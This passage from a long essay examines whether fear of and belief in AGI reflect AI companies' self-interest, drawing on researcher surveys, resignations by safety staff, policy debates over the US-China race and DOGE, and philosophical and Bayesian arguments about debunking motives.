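The historical link to eugenics is partly real. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But his connection to a safety engineer in 2026 is remote, and Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all. It covers both people who founded AGI companies and people who want those companies shut down, so it doesn't show whether someone supports or opposes them.

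Gebru and Torres also recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, for which people can develop safety procedures. This advice doesn't depend on the history. Engineers can test whether a translation program translates well, but it is much less clear what they would test in a machine meant to do everything. People who fear superintelligence could accept the advice for their own reasons.

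*How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), an article in MIT Technology Review, likens AGI to a conspiracy theory because the idea is flexible enough to survive any disappointment and the date of its arrival keeps moving. Some believers do behave like this. But people who expect AGI can point to quite a lot of public evidence, which conspiracy theorists usually have to explain away. For example, a mathematician can check the 2026 proofs without trusting OpenAI. Even if everyone at an AI company held the belief with religious fervour, we would still have to look at what the machines can do.

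### "If we don't build it, China will"

Belief in AGI affects policy most directly through the race with China. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody will build AGI.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a decisive advantage.
3. China must not be first.
4. So the American government should help its companies and avoid slowing them down.

The AI Now Institute says that under both Biden and Trump the government became the industry's "chief enabler", using investment, executive power and a lack of regulation to push American firms ahead. It cites as evidence Ezra Klein's interview with Biden's former adviser and Trump's January 2025 order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. These show that officials accepted the idea of a race, but not that AGI was the reason they helped the industry, because governments often help an industry against foreign rivals.

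The institute's own example illustrates this. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The term "AGI" wasn't yet in use. The American programme failed by its own standards, and Japan's rival programme disappointed too, so Japan never gained the lead the administration had feared.

The companies' own requests are better evidence. In 2025, OpenAI, which stood to gain from lighter rules, asked policymakers for them partly on the grounds of competition with China.

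Belsunces Gonçalves cites Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that technology companies backed and Trump endorsed. This was a lot of political support for a private plan. But the companies also needed data centres to run the products they already sold, so we can't tell from Stargate how much of the support depended on belief in AGI.

Someone can accept the first three steps and still reject the fourth. America built its first atomic bombs through a wartime government project because officials feared that Germany might get there first. If AGI would decide who dominates the world, that is a strong reason for the state to control it rather than leave it to companies that compete for customers. The race argument helps the companies only if people also assume that private firms will reach AGI sooner than a government would and can be trusted with it.

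The AI Now Institute adds that warnings about existential risk make the race worse, because nobody wants a rival to have a machine that could destroy humanity. This is plausible, and Amodei's support for chip export controls is consistent with it. But a shared danger also gives rivals a reason to make agreements, and Amodei proposes those too. Fear of nuclear war led both to larger arsenals and to treaties limiting them.

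### Would AGI replace the civil service?

In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell says he thinks the belief has already damaged the American government. DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was Elon Musk's project to cut federal agencies. Farrell asked someone close to it whether removing the government's expertise would weaken the country. The person replied, in Farrell's paraphrase, that it wouldn't matter because AGI would arrive by late 2026.

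Farrell argues that cuts like DOGE's "follow naturally from the AGI-prepper framework". If a data centre will soon hold a country's worth of geniuses, keeping agencies that pay human scientists seems to make little sense. It is now late 2026, and even the best agent still fails at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. An agency that dismissed its experts because it expected AGI to replace them this year would still need them.

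But the cuts don't follow from the preparedness view. They make sense only if one is confident that AGI will arrive on schedule, work reliably and follow instructions. People can hold the preparedness view without that confidence, and many who hold it doubt that AGI will follow instructions. Suppose a government thinks there is a one-in-five chance of AGI within ten years. If it fires its experts now, it will have nobody to inspect the AI companies and, by its own estimate, a four-in-five chance of spending the decade with neither experts nor AGI.

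People can still draw a bad conclusion from a belief, and Farrell may be right that some did. His direct evidence is one unnamed person's remark. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) say in *AI as social technology* that AGI speculation helped inspire DOGE but was only one of many overlapping causes. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, on his blog Programmable Mutter, Farrell adds that he would be startled if Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, had been reading manifestos about machine rule.

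The paper also suggests that the president, rather than the companies, may gain authority. Farrell and Shalizi quote Dean Ball, the main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan, who imagined AI agents obeying a chief executive instantly and exactly. He noted that this technology was arriving just as Republicans were arguing for a president with complete control of the executive branch. In that future, the president would gain power over civil servants and the AI companies would be suppliers, though they might be very powerful ones if nobody in government could check their work.

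Farrell and Shalizi think this vision misunderstands what officials do. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration had to help unemployed people immediately and stimulate the economy, and the best projects for one purpose weren't always the best for the other. An AI can recommend a balance, but there is no agreed way to score its answer. Whoever trains or instructs the AI would therefore be making a political decision, even if it looked like a technical one.

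### Who gets to say no?

Many people who want society to prepare reject the idea that AGI is inevitable. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop it, which assumes that it can be stopped. The preparedness view also holds that what people do beforehand can change the outcome. The criticism applies much better to people who are trying to build AGI because they think someone else will if they don't, which is the reasoning Altman gave in his 2015 email to Musk.

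Amodei also replies that he doesn't claim this authority. He wants laws, outside evaluators and more time for society to deliberate. But Barkett warns against taking such statements at face value, because a leader who modestly declines authority may be trusted with more of it. A better test than reading more essays is whether a company accepts someone else's power to refuse.

In November 2026 AI leaders argued in public about who should make decisions once AI is superintelligent. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on the 25th that some Anthropic employees think people will hand decision-making power to such systems, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and Altman had both spoken up for human control without naming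 Anthropic. They warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He said AI must remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished governing people, which he doesn't want AI to do, from particular tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish (Axios story reposted by Ya Libnan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*). He also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's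 AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

Amodei's distinction is useful, but it won't always be clear where a task ends and governing begins. An AI that decides which patients see a doctor first is doing a task and also exercising power over people. The Straits Times noted that he didn't address his earlier remarks, which might have shown where he would draw the line.

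Everyone in this argument claimed to be defending human control, but "humans" could mean voters or the people who run AI companies. Amodei was more specific than Wang or Altman because he named democratic processes. The proposals he published five days later would also give someone outside the company the power to refuse, while Altman and Brockman named no role for government in theirs. Judging by their proposals, Amodei was claiming less authority than his rivals, even though Anthropic was the company accused of wanting to give away humanity's authority.

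The critics are right about how things stood in practice. Journalists treated the question of whether humanity should hand over its decisions as a dispute among a few technology executives, all of whom had products to sell. Anthropic had gone public six days earlier, and its rivals had an obvious interest in making it look strange. The government has real power over these companies, as it showed in June when it pulled Anthropic's models, but no law yet gives the public a say in how much AI research may be done by AI. Anthropic decided for itself how much to use Claude in its own work, and the Straits Times reports that by September Claude was writing more than 90% of the company's code and speeding up work on the next model.

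## Do people with nothing to gain share the belief?

If AI companies had exaggerated the danger of AGI for their own benefit, their staff should sound much more worried than everyone else. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues that they don't. The blogger Scott Alexander says experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside, and that the companies' leaders were worried long before they had companies. He helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't neutral, but readers can check most of his evidence.

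### What AI researchers say

Alexander's best evidence about outsiders is a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2024 and reported in 2026. The respondents were 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at big AI conferences. They estimated the chance that advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". More than half said 10% or higher, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. The question covers more than extinction, so someone who expects people to live on comfortably under the permanent rule of machines could also give a high number.

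The 2023 edition of the survey had a similar result. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. On one version of the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority of respondents who gave high estimates pulled the mean up.

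Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace's team contacted in 2023 took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. If nobody who ignored the survey would have put the risk at 10% or more, the true share of researchers who would do so would be 6% to 8%, but such an extreme bias is very unlikely. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that the team paid people to respond. She also looked separately at respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and so had little reason to take part out of fear. Their median estimate was also 5%.

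In 2023, the median answers from researchers in industry and in academia were both at least 5%, so the worry isn't confined to people employed by companies. Alexander says the two groups are equally worried, but the figures don't show that, because 5% is only a minimum for each median.

A rival survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), gives a very different impression. It covers answers from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Asked to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use came first at 11%, and misinformation and lost jobs also came well ahead of existential risk. The survey had a lower response rate than Grace's, with about 8% of the people invited starting it and about 4% included in the results.

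The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put a 5% chance on catastrophe and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. But O'Donovan and colleagues' results count against the idea that most researchers share company leaders' alarm, since few treat catastrophe as AI's main problem, even though many think it is possible. However, 51% of the researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, which is a stronger claim than the preparedness view makes.

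Company researchers in this survey were more likely than the others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. More of them also named hype as their main worry (7% versus 4%). Neither result fits the idea that industry staff spread fear, although the sample covered many kinds of firms, and staff at frontier developers may think differently. The survey also gives the critics some support, because researchers who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI development to go as fast as possible, an attitude any AI company would welcome.

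Company staff do seem more convinced than outsiders on one point, that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the frontier developers' staff. People inside the companies may know more about what the newest models can do, or they may find it easier to believe in a future that would make them rich.

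Past forecasts offer limited evidence on this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI most. AI experts also expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. So the people with less to gain expected less progress, and their forecasts were less accurate. Todd had some stake in this conclusion, because he had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. Also, someone who forecasts AI's progress well may still misjudge its dangers.

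The general public has no obvious reason to exaggerate AI either. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Someone worried about a job or an electricity bill could say this without having heard of AGI, so the polls are better evidence of support for a slowdown than of the belief behind it. The same is true of a newer survey, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

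### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio began publicly warning about AI in 2023. LeCun, the only one of the three who runs an AI company, isn't worried. Alexander values that company at $3 billion.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe. These are five of them:

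| Person | Connection with AI companies | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Academic who runs a nonprofit, LawZero | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Worked for Google until 2023 | 10–20% |
| Paul Christiano | Worked for OpenAI until 2021 | 46% |
| Dario Amodei | Heads Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Yann LeCun | Runs an AI company | Below 0.01% |

The numbers aren't strictly comparable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Amodei explaining that his figure covers anything going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", including through the actions of people and governments. It puts Hinton's estimate at 50%, while Alexander gives a range of 10% to 50%. Still, Bengio and Hinton are roughly as worried as Amodei, and neither has an AI company to promote.

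Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. That is wrong about Hinton, who had worked for Google for years, as Alexander mentions. Hinton gave up his post there so that he could speak freely, but Bengio is the better example of an outsider.

LeCun's new company is betting on a different approach from the one behind chatbots, so he gains if people think chatbots are a dead end. But he was just as dismissive of the danger when he worked for Meta, so his case doesn't prove that money makes people dismiss it. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, also reject the arguments for doom. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) begins by acknowledging that their critics think the company's work will destroy the world. People with a financial stake in AI can evidently hold either view.

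### Worried before they had companies

Amodei's history is the best evidence that a company leader didn't invent his fears to sell a product. Alexander points to a 62-page record of a conversation on 27 October 2013, in which Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others discussed the strategy of Yudkowsky's institute. Amodei didn't work in technology at the time. OpenAI was founded two years later, and Anthropic more than seven years later.

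In July 2017, when Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he worried organisations would race to build AI and neglect safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate instead. He made much the same proposal in September 2026. Alexander also quotes a New Yorker article about Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested to executives that OpenAI might build a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. As Hedley remembers it, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

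That is only one man's memory, but the meeting was private, so Hedley's proposal can't have been an advertisement. Brockman also apparently didn't see how it would help the company beat its competitors.

In his November essay, Amodei writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI could speed up medical research, and that he soon saw it would also bring serious risks. The 2013 conversation suggests he had those risks in mind earlier. On either account, Anthropic's commercial needs can't have caused his fear, though they may affect what he now thinks people should do about it. The evidence is weaker for Sam Altman, because his 2015 email to Elon Musk was also a pitch to a possible donor.

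### Those who left and one who stayed

People who have given up money to warn the public are hard to accuse of doing it for profit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take back former employees' shares, but Kokotajlo couldn't have known that when he refused. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

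Jacob Coxon, who helped train Anthropic's models, resigned on 8 September 2026, about ten weeks before the company went public. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. Coxon warned that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030 (Chen, 2026, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*).

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, quickly agreed with Coxon in public but kept his job. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considered the current risks low but put the risk over the next decade at more than 10%. Chen adds that Hubinger said Anthropic had "no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Anthropic was about to sell shares, and a company in that position would not normally want investors to hear this.

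Other researchers soon joined in:

- Christiano, who had left OpenAI to found a safety nonprofit, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports.
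- Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Both figures appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

Researchers who publicly resign over AI's dangers are a small and unusual sample. A researcher who decides the danger is overblown has little reason to resign with a public statement, and few journalists would cover it if he did. The departures are good evidence that some insiders are sincere, but we can't infer from them how many agree.

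### Who studies AGI, and who pays

People who fear AGI are more likely to choose to study it, so a survey of safety researchers would find a lot of fear even if the real danger were small. This effect can be strong. The paper that gives Grace's median also reports its own survey, taken at a public event at Harvard. The median estimate before the event began was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the figure from Grace's researchers, and the paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend. Grace's survey is better evidence than the opinions of safety specialists because most of its respondents work on something else. Only about a tenth said they had a particular interest in the social effects of machines smarter than humans.

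Much of the money for safety research also comes from people with ties to AI companies. The largest funder has long been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main donor is the Anthropic investor Dustin Moskovitz. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and later went to work for Anthropic.

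Open Philanthropy has funded Grace's group, AI Impacts, too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported critics' complaints about the 2023 survey's framing and its links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has made AI one of its main causes. AI Impacts replies that it has little need to please funders because money for this kind of work is easy to find. Much of the survey's budget also goes to paying respondents, which reduces bias.

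That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Grace rigged the survey. But donors can influence research without rigging it, because they decide which questions researchers can afford to ask. If Moskovitz had been more worried about low pay, there might be a famous annual survey about that instead. Still, he couldn't have chosen the answers that thousands of researchers gave.

National-security professionals seem further removed from the AI industry. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of those surveyed thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level they would accept in pursuing global AI leadership. Respondents included retired senior officers and former under secretaries. But the Future of Life Institute supported the survey. Most of that institute's money came from a 2021 cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder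 of Ethereum, so funding for AI safety doesn't always originate with an AI company.

Ties to AI companies may have the most effect on what people don't say. *What just happened?*, an essay critical of the AI safety community, complains that until recently the community hardly criticised the companies building AGI. This is plausible. A researcher who hopes for a job at Anthropic can safely say that AI might kill everyone, since Anthropic's chief executive says something similar, but would need more courage to say that Anthropic should stop.

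People who have given up money may still have an interest in their careers and reputations. Time magazine put Kokotajlo on its 2024 list of influential people in AI, and PBS interviewed Coxon on television. People are unlikely to give up millions of dollars for publicity, but someone known for a warning may find it harder to withdraw it later.

Richard Seymour and Dave Karpf can accept nearly all of Alexander's evidence, because Seymour already thinks that people who issue the warnings believe them, and Karpf thinks the same of Amodei. Their complaint is about who benefits from the warnings. Alexander gives strong evidence against many commentators' claim that the warnings are a deliberate plot, but a sincere warning can still help a company.

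The independent experts agree with the companies that AI may be very dangerous, but many don't agree that a careful company should therefore build it. Mowshowitz, who is very worried himself, describes Amodei as holding that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, and writes that he "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. If self-interest has distorted Amodei's beliefs, it has more likely made him too confident in Anthropic than too afraid of AI.

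### Does Anthropic act as if the danger is real?

Karpf wrote in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The journalist Judd Legum (2026) was also unimpressed by Amodei's call to slow down, and in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* he found no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models.

Amodei gave a clearer sign on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when he announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The main training moved to January, while smaller-scale research continued.

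In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. The figure comes from a model and can't be very precise, but one would expect a small effect when Anthropic's researchers and its rivals all keep working.

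The estimate is better evidence of how little one company can do alone than of Amodei's sincerity. A company can lose part of its lead by delaying and still make almost no difference to the world. In July, the employees of frontier developers who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had warned that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. The delay also isn't a very demanding test of belief, because a company might want six weeks of security work for ordinary business reasons.

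Putting off the listing would have been a more impressive sacrifice. Amodei could reply that it would have made nobody safer, since a careful company needs money to stay ahead of careless ones. But that reply would justify almost anything that makes Anthropic bigger. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes gives something up to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it had no real choice.

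In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) imagines an ordinary person learning that people sincerely think AI could soon destroy the world and are building it at full speed anyway. He writes that the natural response is to ask whether these people are "some kind of death cult". SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that someone who thinks their AI company is recklessly endangering the world should quit and tell the public.

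Alexander opposes SURA. According to Buterin, he wants to leave room for an alternative plan in which the better companies build very dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin thinks this is equivalent to the openly nationalistic case for racing, since both assume that the good side has to get there first. If Buterin's summary is fair, then Alexander, who argues most fully that AI safety isn't a corporate plot, also defends a plan that AI companies would be happy to follow. That doesn't weaken his evidence about what researchers believe.

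Coxon did roughly what SURA recommends, while Hubinger gave a similar warning but stayed at Anthropic. Hubinger may well be able to reduce the danger more from inside the company, but staying also lets him keep his salary, so his choice is much weaker evidence of his motives than Coxon's.

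## What does a motive show about whether a belief is true?

Even if a critic proved that every executive who warns about AGI does so for money, AGI could still be on its way and could still be dangerous. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a belief false only because of where it came from.

Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control because a study shows she would otherwise lose her seat. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If the position had cost her donations, people might admire her courage, but that wouldn't make it right either. Similarly, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is good evidence that he was sincere, but sincere people are often mistaken.

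In 1941, the writer C. S. Lewis made fun of the fallacy of explaining why someone holds a belief instead of showing what is wrong with it. He invented a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. The boy's mother tells her husband that he only says so because he is a man. Critics make the same mistake when they assume that AGI is a fantasy and go straight to asking who profits from it.

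### When origins matter

Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes a liar's testimony, which deserves little credit, from a liar's argument, which may still be sound. When Dario Amodei describes what he has seen inside Anthropic, he is giving testimony, so it matters that he runs the company. When he argues that researchers could use a slowdown to study dangerous behaviour in current models, anyone can check his reasoning without trusting him. His estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity is closer to testimony because it depends so much on his own judgement.

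A belief's origins also matter when someone offers its popularity as evidence that it is true. People often argue that AI must be dangerous because so many experts fear it. Klement points out that this is already an argument about causes, since it assumes experts believe in the danger because it is real. A critic can then fairly suggest another cause, such as money or pressure to conform. If the critic's explanation is better, the argument from expert opinion fails, though other arguments for the danger may still succeed.

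Philosophers call the critic's move a debunking argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives its general form:

1. Some process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That process does not track the truth.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

If someone decides what to believe by tossing a coin, what they believe doesn't depend on what is true. Self-interest, vanity and affection can work in a similar way. Kahane imagines a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would admire the opposite just as much. To debunk a belief in AGI, a critic would therefore have to show that the believer would hold it whether or not it were true.

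Discrediting a belief by its motive is harder than finding the motive, because the process behind the belief has to explain it so fully that it leaves no role for evidence. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't count against the theory of relativity. Motives can also lead people to good reasons. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, Marx could have gone on to find good arguments for them.

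In *Debunking Debunking*, Bourget and Mendelovici (2023) describe a child called Gabby. A random cosmic event gives her an unshakeable belief that ripe Gala apples are red, before she has ever seen one. She later sees plenty of red Gala apples. Her belief still has an absurd cause, but she now has good evidence for it. An executive might likewise have started worrying about AI because of a science-fiction novel and now have test results that justify the worry.

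Even a successful debunking argument doesn't show that the belief is false. As Klement explains, that would require the belief's source to be wrong more often than right. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time. Believing the opposite of whatever AI executives say would make sense only if they were right less often than the toy.

### Company leaders and independent scientists

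Amodei feared AI before Anthropic existed, so profit can't explain how that fear began, but it might explain why he still believes that AGI is coming soon. His fortune depends on Anthropic, so he has little reason to look for evidence that AGI is impossible. But a critic would have to show that he would ignore such evidence if he came across it, and nobody has shown this.

The debunking argument works better against the founder's belief that a careful company should build AGI, which many equally worried outsiders reject. Self-interest would explain why he disagrees with them, but he may also have started the company because he already held the belief.

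Critics need a different explanation for independent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, who have no AI company to promote. These scientists may enjoy the attention, or they may like to think that their life's work is important enough to end the world. Either motive is possible, but a critic would need evidence for it. A desire for fame also can't explain the answers of researchers who said in a survey that catastrophe was possible and then returned to their work.

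Kahane, writing about ethics, thinks debunking matters most where people run out of reasons and have to rely on intuition. This applies to only some claims about AI. Anyone with the right software can check a machine-verified proof, whatever the company that published it hoped to gain. But people who have read the same research can still disagree about whether the risk of catastrophe is 5% or 25%, and a financial interest could move someone's estimate from one to the other without their noticing.

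### How much should a warning change our minds?

A debunking argument can also weaken evidence without destroying it. Bourget and Mendelovici use probability to explain this. In one of their examples, Carlos thinks Bob is a good student because Alice gave him an A, and then learns that Alice gives everyone an A. Bob would have got an A even if he were a bad student, so the grade is no longer evidence. In general, a fact supports a belief only if the fact is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false.

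To apply this to AI, suppose we start out thinking there is a 30% chance that the danger is real. All the figures here are invented. A company would warn us with probability 0.9 if the danger were real. Because warnings might help the company, it would also warn us with probability 0.6 if the danger were not real. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability after a warning:

P(real | warning) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39%

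In 1,000 similar cases, the danger would be real in 300, and the company would warn in 270 of those. It would also warn in 420 of the 700 cases where the danger is not real. So 270 of its 690 warnings, or 39%, would be correct.

The same calculation for other sources gives quite different results:

| Source | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Probability of danger after the warning |
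|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% |
| Independent scientist | 0.6 | 0.2 | 56% |
| Source that warns regardless | 0.8 | 0.8 | 30% |

The scientist is less likely than the company to warn us about a real danger, but he also gives fewer false alarms. His warning is stronger evidence because he is 3 times as likely to give it when the danger is real as when it isn't, compared with 1.5 times for the company.

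The source that warns whether or not there is danger is like Alice with her As, so we should ignore its warning and stay at 30%. We shouldn't go below 30%, because a useless warning is no evidence that we are safe. People make this mistake when they hear an executive's warning and become surer that the danger is made up.

The company's 0.6 probability of a false alarm covers honest errors as well as salesmanship. It also depends on whether warnings help a company, and the evidence on that is mixed. If warnings mostly drove away customers and attracted regulators, that probability might be only 0.3. The company's warning would then count as much as the scientist's and raise our estimate to 56%. So evidence about who profits from a warning matters to whether we should believe it, but only because it changes how likely we think a false alarm is.

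On the original figures, we would learn more from the company's silence than from its warning. It would stay silent with probability 0.1 if the danger were real and 0.4 if it were not, so silence would lower our estimate of the danger's probability from 30% to about 10%.

### Two witnesses who have talked

A second scientist just like the first would raise the probability that the danger is real from 56% to 79% if the two reached their views independently. If the second only repeats what the first told him, the probability stays at 56%. Most real cases fall in between. Suppose the second scientist has read the first one's warning and done some checking, and would now give the same warning with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. His warning would then raise the probability from 56% to 63%.

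Kahane quotes a related point by the philosopher Derek Parfit about attitudes that evolution has given to everyone. If we would all have an attitude even if it were unjustified, the fact that we all have it is no reason to think it justified. Agreement among AI companies has some of this weakness. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic knew many of the same people, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. The signatures of all three companies' heads on the 2023 statement on extinction are therefore weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be.

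Safety researchers who learned to worry about AGI from Nick Bostrom or Eliezer Yudkowsky aren't fully independent witnesses. But people can learn an idea from someone and then check it, as physicists did with Einstein's theory of relativity. The more checking these researchers did, the more their agreement counts as evidence. Critics of the industry also read and quote one another, so ten articles calling AGI a sales pitch may contain only one or two independent judgements.

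### Does the belief exist because it benefits someone?

A critic who says that belief in AGI exists *because* it serves AI companies is making a much stronger claim than that it serves them. Rain benefits umbrella makers, but that benefit doesn't cause the rain. Philosophers call the stronger claim a functional explanation, one that explains a thing by its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytical Marxism* describes a dispute between G. A. Cohen and Jon Elster, both sympathetic to Marx, about whether such explanations work for societies.

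Cohen's favourite example was that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. He thought Marx's theory of history needed the same kind of explanation. In that theory, an economic system lasts because it helps a society's productive power grow, and people replace it when it no longer does. Elster accepted such explanations in biology but thought society lacks the conditions that justify them there. He therefore wanted anyone who explains a social fact by its benefits to show, at least in outline, how individuals' choices produce it.

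Cohen replied that an explanation can be good before anyone knows the mechanism. In his example, nineteenth-century Darwinians were right about hollow bones, and twentieth-century genetics only improved their explanation. People do often know that something happens before they know how. But his example suggests that a critic needs at least a rough mechanism, since Darwin had one in natural selection even though he didn't understand genetics.

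Belief in AGI is older than the AI companies, so their interests can't explain where it came from. But those interests could help explain why so many powerful people hold it now, much as natural selection explains why hollow bones spread but not why the first bird had them.

One possible mechanism is the selection of founders. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible won't start a company to build it, and neither will someone who is sure it would kill everyone. That leaves people who think AGI is possible, and either not very dangerous or safer in their own hands. Kahane describes a similar effect in philosophy. Most philosophers agree that a thought experiment about a machine that supplies pleasant experiences refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates aren't convinced, but few of them go on to graduate school. The agreement among professionals therefore partly reflects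 who stayed in the subject, and it could arise without anyone being dishonest.

Funding can also spread a belief. Elon Musk helped fund OpenAI partly because he feared AI, and donors with similar fears have paid for much of the research on AI safety. Their money gives believers salaries, institutes and time to write, so the public hears from them more often than it otherwise would. The funding doesn't explain why the donors were afraid.

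People also reason their way towards conclusions that suit them. An engineer with millions of dollars in Anthropic shares would probably rather believe that AGI is near than that the shares are overpriced. The same engineer would rather believe that careful work can make AGI safe than that he should resign. This kind of motivated reasoning could easily produce faith in AGI and in one's employer. It explains fear of AGI less well, because that fear is unwelcome to someone who is building AGI.

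Researchers could test all of these. If founders are selected for their beliefs, they should have held them before they founded anything, as Amodei did. If employees' reasoning is motivated, they should become more confident in their company's plans after they receive shares and less confident after they sell them. To measure the effect of funding, researchers could compare start-ups with similar technical records to see whether those that talk about AGI raise more money. Until somebody does this work, the claim that the belief spread partly because it helps AI companies remains a reasonable guess.

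### Can a true belief serve power?

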